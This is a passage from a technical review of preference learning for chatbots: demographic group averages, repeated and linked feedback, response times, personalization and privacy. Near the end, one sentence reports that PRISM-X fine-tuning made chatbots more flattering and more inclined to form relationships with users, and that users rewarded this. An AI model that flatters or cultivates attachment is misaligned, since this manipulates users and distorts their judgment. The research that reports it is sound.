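The study also supports the earlier point that averages can be enough to train a shared model. Averaging each response's ratings before training reduced toxicity by 0.229, nearly as much as keeping every rating did.

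Other studies find little difference between groups. *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025) found no significant effect of location, language or experience on people's overall preference for responses edited to reduce risks. However, it estimated that speakers of South Asian first languages were 50% less likely than native English speakers to prefer the edited response, so it may have missed real differences.

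### How both findings can be true

Suppose two equally large groups approve of a response at rates of 60% and 40%. Overall approval is 50%, so individual answers have a variance of $0.5\times0.5=0.25$. Each group's rate is 0.1 away from the overall rate, so the variance between groups is $0.1^2=0.01$. Group membership therefore accounts for

$$\frac{0.01}{0.25}=4\%$$

of the variance in individual answers. Someone who doesn't know a person's group can guess that person's answer correctly only 50% of the time. Knowing the group raises this to 60%.

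More generally, if the two rates are $d$ apart and centred on 50%, group membership explains $d^2$ of the variance, and the best guess is right with probability $0.5+d/2$. A gap of 10 percentage points explains 1% of the variance, and a gap of 40 points explains 16%.

Even so, the 20-point gap is easy to detect. With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error of the gap is about 2 points, so the result would be highly significant. The same study could therefore find a clear difference between group averages and still leave 96% of the variance in individual ratings unexplained.

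This also helps explain why models trained on different groups' feedback can behave differently. If people answered 100 questions like this one, and their answers were independent once we knew their group, we could identify someone's group from their number of approvals about 98% of the time, because small differences add up. The group would still predict any single answer only 60% of the time. Fine-tuning also combines many ratings, so a model can learn a group's tendency even though many members don't share it.

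Some group differences don't improve the best guess about an individual's rating. If two groups approve at 90% and 70%, the best guess for everybody is "approves", whether or not we know their group. Knowing the group only helps us estimate how likely that guess is to be right.

### Whether finer groups do better

Gender or age alone may be too coarse to predict individual ratings, as Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledged in 2023. For example, a man's education may change how his gender affects his ratings. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) examined such combined effects among 252 people in the United States and India who judged the safety of 1,340 chatbot conversations. Neither race nor gender had a clear effect by itself. But the odds that East Asian women would call a conversation unsafe were about half those of White men, while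 South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem. Averages by race or by gender would partly hide these differences.

Combining attributes explained little more of the variation in ratings than treating them separately. A model with separate effects for race, gender, age, education and phase of data collection explained 28.1% of the variation, and allowing race to interact with the others raised this to 29.7%. Much of this variation probably isn't demographic, because the largest differences were between phases, which used different conversations and raters. When the model also included a term for each rater and each conversation, it explained 60.4% with or without the interactions. The variation explained by the interactions could therefore also be attributed to particular raters or conversations.

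Demographic groups can predict ratings much better for a particular item. In one conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied cheerfully. Among 25 White raters, 36% called this unsafe, compared with 70% of 23 Black raters. Guessing each person's answer from their race would be right for 32 of these 48 people (67%) and wrong for 16, while making the same guess for everyone would be right for 25 (52%).

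Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, dispute the 2023 result. They used toxicity ratings from the same source and a second dataset on hate speech, and described each rater by seven or eight attributes, including political ideology. Their method learns to use these attributes to place people with similar ratings close together and people who disagree further apart. In the table, higher F1 scores are better, and 1 is perfect.

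| Model | Hate speech | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, trained on majority labels | 0.415 | 0.486 |
| A separate output for each person, without demographics | 0.608 | 0.543 |
| Text and a simple list of attributes | 0.687 | 0.616 |
| Zhang and Çöltekin's method | 0.725 | 0.645 |

They argue that most people gave too few ratings, about 20, to train a separate output for each person, and that this is also why the 2023 experiment didn't benefit from demographics. This is a fair criticism of that design.

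But their own test doesn't show that demographics predict new people's ratings. They separated the training and test data by text, so the same person could appear in both. Of the 2,316 raters in the hate-speech dataset, 2,315 appear in the training data and 2,263 in the test data, so at least 2,262 of the people in the test data also supplied training ratings. For toxicity, the same calculation gives at least two-thirds. With seven or eight attributes each, many people probably have unique profiles that could work as IDs, as in *Beyond Demographics*. The text-only model was also at a disadvantage because it learned from majority labels but had to predict individual ones.

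The value-profile study provides a better test of this claim. It used 18 demographic variables with ratings from the same toxicity dataset, and it tested predictions on new people. The gain from demographics was small and not statistically significant. This result isn't conclusive, because a model needs data from many people to learn how a large number of attributes combine. In *Beyond Demographics*, for instance, the model was trained on offensiveness ratings from only 183 people when it was tested on new raters.

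### Groups based on behaviour

Sorensen and colleagues also grouped people by their answers. Their algorithm starts with 100 value profiles, chooses a few that together predict people's ratings best, and assigns each person to the one that fits them best. With two groups, the method kept 60% of the useful information in people's past answers about chatbot safety and 51% in the survey of political opinions. With eight, it did about as well on these datasets as giving each person their own profile. The method was less successful on hate speech and moral judgments, perhaps because people disagree about those in more varied ways.

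These behavioural groups predicted ratings better than the best single demographic grouping, even with the same number of groups or fewer. In the political survey, they largely matched ideology, and one group consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives. In the chatbot-safety data, one group was more tolerant of offensive language and the other was more sensitive to possible harm. These two groups cut across demographic categories almost evenly, so averages by age or country would have hidden the difference.

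A developer needs some of a person's own ratings to assign them to a behavioural group, so this approach doesn't work when the data contain only averages for existing groups. The approach does show that a few well-chosen groups can sometimes capture much of the information in people's past answers.

### Useful for estimation, or descriptive of members

Whether groups differ enough to help with estimation is a separate question from whether a group's average describes its members. The answers can differ, as these pairs of equally large groups show:

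| Approval in the two groups | Variance explained by group | Best guess without and with the group | Can the gap help with estimation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 95% | 0% | 95%, 95% | No |
| 95% and 5% | 81% | 50%, 95% | Yes |
| 60% and 40% | 4% | 50%, 60% | Yes, with more data |
| 50% and 50% | 0% | 50%, 50% | No |

Methods such as weakly supervised clustering need the group averages to differ. They therefore cannot use the groups in the first row, even though each average describes its members well, but they can use the groups in the third row, where the averages describe their members poorly. Under the earlier formula for estimating how satisfied users behave, groups at 60% and 40% need about seven times as much data as groups at 80% and 20%. Group data can therefore be useful even when it predicts individual ratings poorly, provided that the other assumptions hold.

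*Demographic Pluralism* (2026) simulates surveys by using a language model to estimate how demographic groups would answer a question, then combining the estimates into a prediction for the whole population. Adding religion and ethnicity to age and gender improved the match with people's actual answers by 0.199 on the VITAL benchmark, but only by 0.023 on GlobalOpinionQA. Both figures use the Jensen–Shannon measure of how far apart two distributions are. Adding education made almost no further difference.

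The benefit of using demographic attributes may depend on how much people disagree. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models given these attributes generally predicted answers better when people's responses to a question varied a lot than when they varied little. Models without attributes showed the opposite pattern. This may be because attributes encourage a model to predict differences even when most people agree.

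### Consequences for the four targets

Groups predict individuals poorly, but this doesn't make the conditional means wrong. If the characteristic of interest is group membership itself, the conditional means are exactly 60% and 40%. Using them instead of the overall 50% reduces the expected squared error in predicting an individual answer from 0.25 to 0.24. A developer who wants a model to reflect each group's average opinion can use these figures, however much the members disagree.

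For the type mixture, the gap shows that people differ in their probability of approving, but little else. The studies that used past answers suggest that some of the remaining 96% of the variance is persistent disagreement, because a person's earlier ratings help predict later ones. Part of that disagreement may be a general habit of rating strictly or leniently. Either way, the evidence comes from individual ratings and could not have come from group averages.

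The best group-based guess about one person's preference on one response is wrong 40% of the time. Asking each person would avoid these errors only where people have firm views. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on individual ratings across a large collection of datasets and found that they generally did better for people who tended to agree with others. People who gave more ratings were not significantly easier to predict. The people whom a group average describes worst may therefore also be among the hardest to model individually.

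Group averages give every member the same predictions, no matter how many responses are rated. Suppose 60% of a group prefers the more popular option in each of ten comparisons. With these same ten averages, the share of members who agree with the majority all ten times could be only 0.6%, if the answers are independent, or 60%, if the same people are in the majority each time.

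## What linked and richer individual feedback adds

If the developer knew which answers came from the same person, two of those ten comparisons would be enough to distinguish the two cases. About 36% of members would side with the majority both times if each member's answers were independent, and 60% would if the same people were always in the majority. Linking answers requires only a record that the same person gave both, not their name. Other additions, such as a "no preference" button or a record of how long each choice took, don't need a link. Most of these additions improve our knowledge of the population, but learning much about one person requires a longer series of that person's answers.

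### Asking the same person twice

Suppose a company asks users to compare responses A and B, then asks the same users again a few weeks later. Score a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the covariance between the two answers equals persistent disagreement, $\tau$. Someone of type $z$ has an average score of $m(z)$, and the two answers are independent once we know the type. The expected product of that person's answers is therefore $m(z)^2$. Averaging over types gives

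$$E[Y_1Y_2]=E[m(z)^2]=\mu^2+\tau,$$

and subtracting $\mu^2$ leaves $\tau$. Wavering cancels out over two occasions, while a stable preference affects both answers.

For example, suppose 60% of users choose A each time, so $\mu=0.2$, and 10% of users change their answer. The product of a user's two answers is +1 for 90% of users and −1 for the rest, which averages 0.8, so $\tau=0.8-0.04=0.76$. If every user instead chose A independently with probability 0.6 each time, 48% would change their answer and $\tau$ would be 0. Equivalently, $\tau$ is always twice the gap between how often two different users disagree and how often a user disagrees with their own earlier answer. In the first case these rates are 48% and 10%, a gap of 38 points.

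The calculation fails if people remember their first answer. Someone who had no preference, clicked at random and later repeated that choice to be consistent would count as having a firm view. Waiting longer before asking again reduces this problem, but people may have changed their minds by then.

If 400 people answer twice and the company already knows the overall split precisely, the standard error of $\tau$ in this example is about 0.03. Saravanan and colleagues prove a more cautious guarantee, which covers every possible population. It requires about 3,500 people who answer twice and 14,000 who answer once, for each question, to be within 0.1 with 95% confidence.

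Even a perfect estimate of $\tau$ gives only the spread of the type mixture on one question. It doesn't show whether people form two camps or a continuum, or which side anyone is on.

### Letting people abstain

A "no preference" option measures the non-binary share, $\alpha$, directly. Suppose 40% of users choose A, 20% choose B and 40% say they have no preference. Then $\alpha=0.4$ and $\mu=0.4-0.2=0.2$. If the form had forced a choice, the undecided users would have split evenly, giving A a 60% majority. Knowing $\alpha$ also lowers the highest possible value of $\tau$ from 0.96 to 0.56.

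Repeated answers and abstention complement each other. Saravanan and colleagues simulated questions on which people mostly agreed, persistently disagreed or often had no preference. Repeated answers identified the questions with persistent disagreement but could not separate the other two kinds. Abstention identified those on which people often had no preference but could not separate agreement from disagreement. Using both was the only way to separate all three reliably. The simulated data followed the model exactly, so the simulation doesn't test how real people abstain. Some will abstain because the responses seem equally good, and others because they can't compare the responses or don't want to read them.

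### Recovering the average reward

Linked answers also help a developer who wants the average reward of each response, which anonymous comparisons can't determine. Let $\Delta$ be one person's reward for a response minus their reward for the alternative, let $\bar\Delta$ be the average of this lead across people, and let $\sigma$ be the Bradley–Terry curve that turns a lead into a probability. Shirali and colleagues start from the approximation

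$$E[\sigma(\Delta)]\approx\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta).$$

Ordinary DPO keeps only the first term, as if everyone had the average lead. The second term requires the variance of the lead, which two comparisons by the same person can supply. Shirali and colleagues train a model on such pairs to predict $J$, the probability that one person would choose the response on two separate occasions. If $p$ is the overall share who choose it, then

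$$\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)\approx\frac{J-p^2}{\sigma'(\bar\Delta)^2}.$$

The numerator is the covariance from the previous example, apart from a factor of four that comes from scoring choices as 0 and 1. The two comparisons in the training data can concern different prompts, so nobody has to answer the same question twice, but the model then has to generalise to repeated questions, which are absent from its training data.

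Suppose half of users put a response ahead by 2 and the other half are indifferent, so its true average lead is 1. The response wins 69% of comparisons, from which ordinary training estimates a lead of 0.80. The correction raises this estimate to 1.01, but it is less accurate when people differ more. In the earlier divided population, $b$ wins two-thirds of comparisons and has an average lead of 1.98, but ordinary training estimates 0.69. No lead fits the corrected formula exactly, and the closest is about 1.15.

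In a small simulation with three types of user, ordinary DPO favoured compromise responses, while the corrected version favoured those with the highest average reward. Shirali and colleagues also tested a method that needs much more information: a label from every type of user for each pair. It trains only on pairs where all the types agree. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that everyone prefers one response rather than the other depend only on the sum of the types' differences in reward between the two responses, which gives the average. With three invented preferences about length, the method raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any training loss of this general form must discard every pair on which the types disagree if it is to find the best policy.

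How many times would each person have to answer? Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study this for rankings of chatbots by average usefulness. Their method writes a person's lead as a series,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k},$$

where $p$ is the probability that this person prefers the first chatbot on a given task. The term $p^k$ is the chance of preferring it $k$ times in a row, so estimating it takes $k$ answers from the same person. For someone with a true lead of 1, the first five terms add up as follows:

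| Answers per person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated lead, averaged over many such people | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

Each extra answer removes roughly 40% of the remaining error. The number of repeats therefore grows only with the logarithm of the precision required, and Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do better. In a randomized version, most people answer once or twice, a few answer many times, and the long runs get extra weight. In simulations, this took between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per person and task on average. The developer still needs many people, and the theory assumes that repeated answers are independent and that rewards have known limits. Existing data do not meet even this modest requirement. The chatbot leaderboard Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in January 2024, an average of fewer than three each, and there is no reason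 to expect that a user's votes concerned the same pair and task.

Response times can be used to recover the average reward without any link between answers. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model, a standard psychological model of quick choices. In this model, evidence fluctuates randomly but drifts at a rate $v$, the person's reward difference between the two options. The person chooses when the evidence reaches a boundary at $b$ or $-b$. The choices alone follow the Bradley–Terry model. The average time to decide is $b\tanh(bv)/v$, so people with stronger preferences decide faster on average.

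This separates the united and divided populations, even though two-thirds of each choose the same response. With the boundary set at 1, everybody in the united population takes 0.96 units of time on average. In the divided population, the enthusiasts take 0.43 and the others 0.97. Echenique and colleagues derive a formula that converts each choice and its time into an unbiased estimate of that person's reward difference. Each estimate is very noisy, but the average over many anonymous people approaches the true average, however much preferences vary. The paper also shows how to estimate the boundary, mainly from the fastest responses.

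The formula assumes that everyone has the same boundary. If some people are more cautious, their slowness looks like a weak preference. Reading time is probably a bigger problem for chatbots, because someone may spend a minute reading two long answers and a second choosing. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both, but their test on real people used choices between money now and money later, which take little reading. Standard preference datasets for language models don't yet record response times.

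### Choosing among three responses

A person who ranks three responses gives three linked comparisons. Such rankings can distinguish the two populations behind the earlier calibrated ensembles, even though every pair splits 50–50 in both. If people pick their favourite of the three, nobody in the first population picks B, while half of the second population does.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue on these grounds that training should use feedback on three responses at a time (ternary preferences). They show that binary comparisons generally can't identify hidden types when each person gives only a few, but rankings of three or more responses can. Like the earlier results on mixtures, this requires assumptions about how people choose. Their training method uses expectation–maximization to estimate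 each annotator's probable type and train a separate chatbot for each type. Shirali and colleagues point out that the method isn't guaranteed to find the right types.

The comparison format is therefore part of what *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls "ballot design". Ranking three responses takes longer than choosing between two, but it may be a better use of an annotator's time than judging a second, unrelated pair. Three-way rankings still yield only the type mixture.

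### Placing a new person with a few answers

A developer can learn a new person's preferences from fewer answers if other people's answers have already shown how preferences tend to vary. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) first uses many people's linked answers to learn $K$ prototypes, or typical patterns of preference. It then describes each person as a blend of these prototypes, with weights that add up to 1. For a new person, the prototypes stay fixed and the method estimates only the weights, which with two prototypes means a single number. Chen and colleagues prove that, once there are enough other users, the number of answers needed from each new person grows with $K$, not with the much larger number of features that describe a response.

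Chen and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. With ten answers from each new user, it predicted that user's other choices 91.6% of the time, compared with 92.8% for users in the training data. A model trained on everyone's answers together was right 55% of the time for new users. But the preferences were artificial. A rule made most users prefer longer summaries and the rest prefer shorter ones, so a single answer would be almost enough to tell which kind of user someone was. Real people differ in more ways, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't represent anyone whose preferences lie outside the range of the prototypes.

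In-context reward adaptation gives a language model a few of a new person's choices as part of its input, and the model predicts the next one without further training or explicitly estimating weights. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) tested this on 42 people who chose between pairs of food gambles. The table shows accuracy for people outside the training data.

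| Previous answers supplied | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 58.1% | 62.5% | 63.1% |
| Choices and response times | 60.5% | 66.7% | 70.5% |

Response times helped, but the results may not hold for single individuals because the researchers pooled participants into small sets and treated each set as one new type. The supporting theory also averages over several people who share the same rewards. Sun and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer can stay wrong about a new person even with unlimited binary choices. This is a limit of the simplified transformer, and their claim that adaptation from such choices is impossible goes too far. Under their own assumptions, fitting a logistic regression to enough of one person's varied choices would recover that person's rewards.

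Results for real opinions of chatbot responses are closer to the food experiment than to the Reddit one. On Arena data, *P-GenRM* (2026) reports 59.8% accuracy with one earlier preference from a user, 64.6% with two and 72.7% with three; a fourth made no difference. On PRISM, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot responses, the same method reached 65% to 68%. Shared structure seems to matter a lot at this scale. *EXACT* (2026) tested separate reward models for ten PRISM participants, with about 20 comparisons each, and these were right only 50% to 59% of the time.

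Better predictions may also bring little benefit to users. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited PRISM participants back after two years, and 530 of them talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which. They preferred a chatbot fine-tuned on PRISM to both the original model and one given a description of the user. But a version adapted to each person's own ratings was only marginally better than one trained on everybody's ratings together. Some preferences may have changed in two years. A shared model can also adapt to each person to some extent, because people's prompts show part of what they want. This is the most relevant test available, because the people judging each personalized chatbot had provided the ratings that shaped it.

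### Averages for most people and linked answers from a few

A company doesn't need linked answers from everyone. Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting anonymous choices by default and repeated answers from a smaller calibration sample. A company that has only group averages could add a similar sample. The averages would give a precise estimate of each group's overall approval, and the company could use the sample to estimate persistent disagreement, the share of people without a preference, and how preferences on different questions are correlated.

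The two sources can also train one model. *∝SVM for Learning with Label Proportions* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2013) describes a method that searches for individual labels and a classifier together, so that the labels match each bag's known average and the classifier separates them clearly. If some individual labels are available, the method keeps those fixed and guesses only the rest. Adding group data doesn't always help, though. In one of the earlier experiments with sentences, a model trained on both sources did worse than one trained on individual labels alone.

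The linked sample has to resemble the rest of the group in more than its averages. Suppose 5% of a group volunteer to have their answers linked, and 60% of both the volunteers and the whole group prefer response A. The volunteers hold firm views, with $\tau=0.76$. If everyone else wavers, each choosing A six times out of ten, $\tau$ for the whole group is only about 0.04. Comparing the averages wouldn't reveal this difference. It could plausibly happen in practice, because people with firm opinions may well be more willing to take part in a study of them.

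Choosing people at random solves the problem only if most of them agree to take part and stay. About 35% of the PRISM participants returned for the second study. If participation depends on known characteristics, such as age or how often someone uses the product, the company can give more weight to underrepresented participants, but it then has to assume that participants and non-participants with the same characteristics have similar preferences. It should also draw from every deployment, because disagreement among one customer's employees is weak evidence of how much people disagree elsewhere. The questions and interface should be the same as for everyone else.

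Some of the richer feedback can itself take the form of averages:

| Added feedback | What it recovers | Could the company keep only averages? |
|---|---|---|
| The same question twice | Persistent disagreement on that question | Yes, the share who changed their answer |
| A "no preference" option | The share without a strict preference | Yes |
| A pick from three responses | Part of the type mixture | Yes, the share who picked each response |
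| Choices with response times | The average strength of preference | Yes, if each user's device applies the formula first |
| Several answers to different questions | One person's preferences across items | No |

A user's phone could check whether two answers match and report only the result, so the company would never hold a linked record. For personalization, the sample can supply prototypes, but the company still needs some answers from anyone outside the sample before it can assign that person to a prototype.

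### Averages and privacy

Companies may choose averages to protect privacy, but averaging alone doesn't guarantee it. If a company reports 60% approval among ten users, then 56% among the nine who remain after one leaves, anyone can work out that the person who left had approved.

Differential privacy is a formal standard that prevents this. It requires that changing one person's answer can make any published result at most $e^\varepsilon$ times as likely, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection. A common way to meet it is to add random noise to the number of approvals. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, which limits the change to a factor of 1.65, the noise typically changes the count by about three. This is negligible in a group of 1,000 but shifts the approval rate in a group of ten by nearly 30 percentage points.

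Without such noise, if a developer can work out who was dissatisfied by combining approval rates with behavioural logs, so can anyone else who obtains the same data. Yu and colleagues noted in 2013 that methods like theirs raise concerns about leaks of sensitive personal information from label proportions. Linked answers increase the risk because they can identify people. Twenty yes-or-no answers have more than a million possible combinations, so a supposedly anonymous record may match only one person. Two answers to one question reveal far less, which is a reason to collect no more links than the target requires.

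The conflict is much sharper for some targets than for others. Conditional means, persistent disagreement and type mixtures describe populations, so a company with enough participants can estimate them even with added noise. Differential privacy doesn't stop anyone from applying these results to individuals. If a private study finds that 90% of nurses under 35 approve of something, an observer can guess the opinion of a young nurse who never took part. But a result that barely depends on one person's answers can't reveal what is peculiar to that person, which is what personalization needs. A company can get around this by publishing only the shared prototypes, with noise added, and keeping each person's weights on their own device.

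### The case for personalization and its costs

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that developers should collect individual preferences despite these difficulties. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, training on the average favours directness for everybody. A user who prefers caveats and is also in the minority on formality and length gets an answer that is unsuitable in all three ways. Gârbacea cites gains of 15% to 30% for personalized models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized writing and classification. She also argues that models could serve people with unusual preferences better without serving anyone else worse.

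A separate model for each of a billion users would be impractical, but Gârbacea argues that a company can keep one large model and store a small set of adjustments for each person, and that existing software can serve thousands of these sets on a single graphics processor. This argument is persuasive about computing, but the shortage of data from each person is harder to address. Gârbacea points to methods that learn from a few examples, but the evidence from PRISM suggests that a few examples give only moderate accuracy, and PRISM-X found little advantage over pooled training. The promised improvement for minorities also depends on the system recognising them correctly.

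Gârbacea concedes that even preferences about style can reveal someone's politics or health, and that a detailed profile could help a system manipulate its user. The proposed safeguards include collecting less data, training on users' devices, differential privacy, and letting people inspect and delete what the system has learned. Personalization would cover things like tone and length, while facts and safety rules would stay the same for everyone. That boundary doesn't remove every risk. Fine-tuning in PRISM-X made the chatbots more flattering and more inclined to form a relationship with the user, and participants rewarded both in short conversations.

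Kirk and colleagues also asked participants how a chatbot should learn their preferences. Participants favoured being asked directly over having their preferences inferred from demographics, chat history or psychological profiles.
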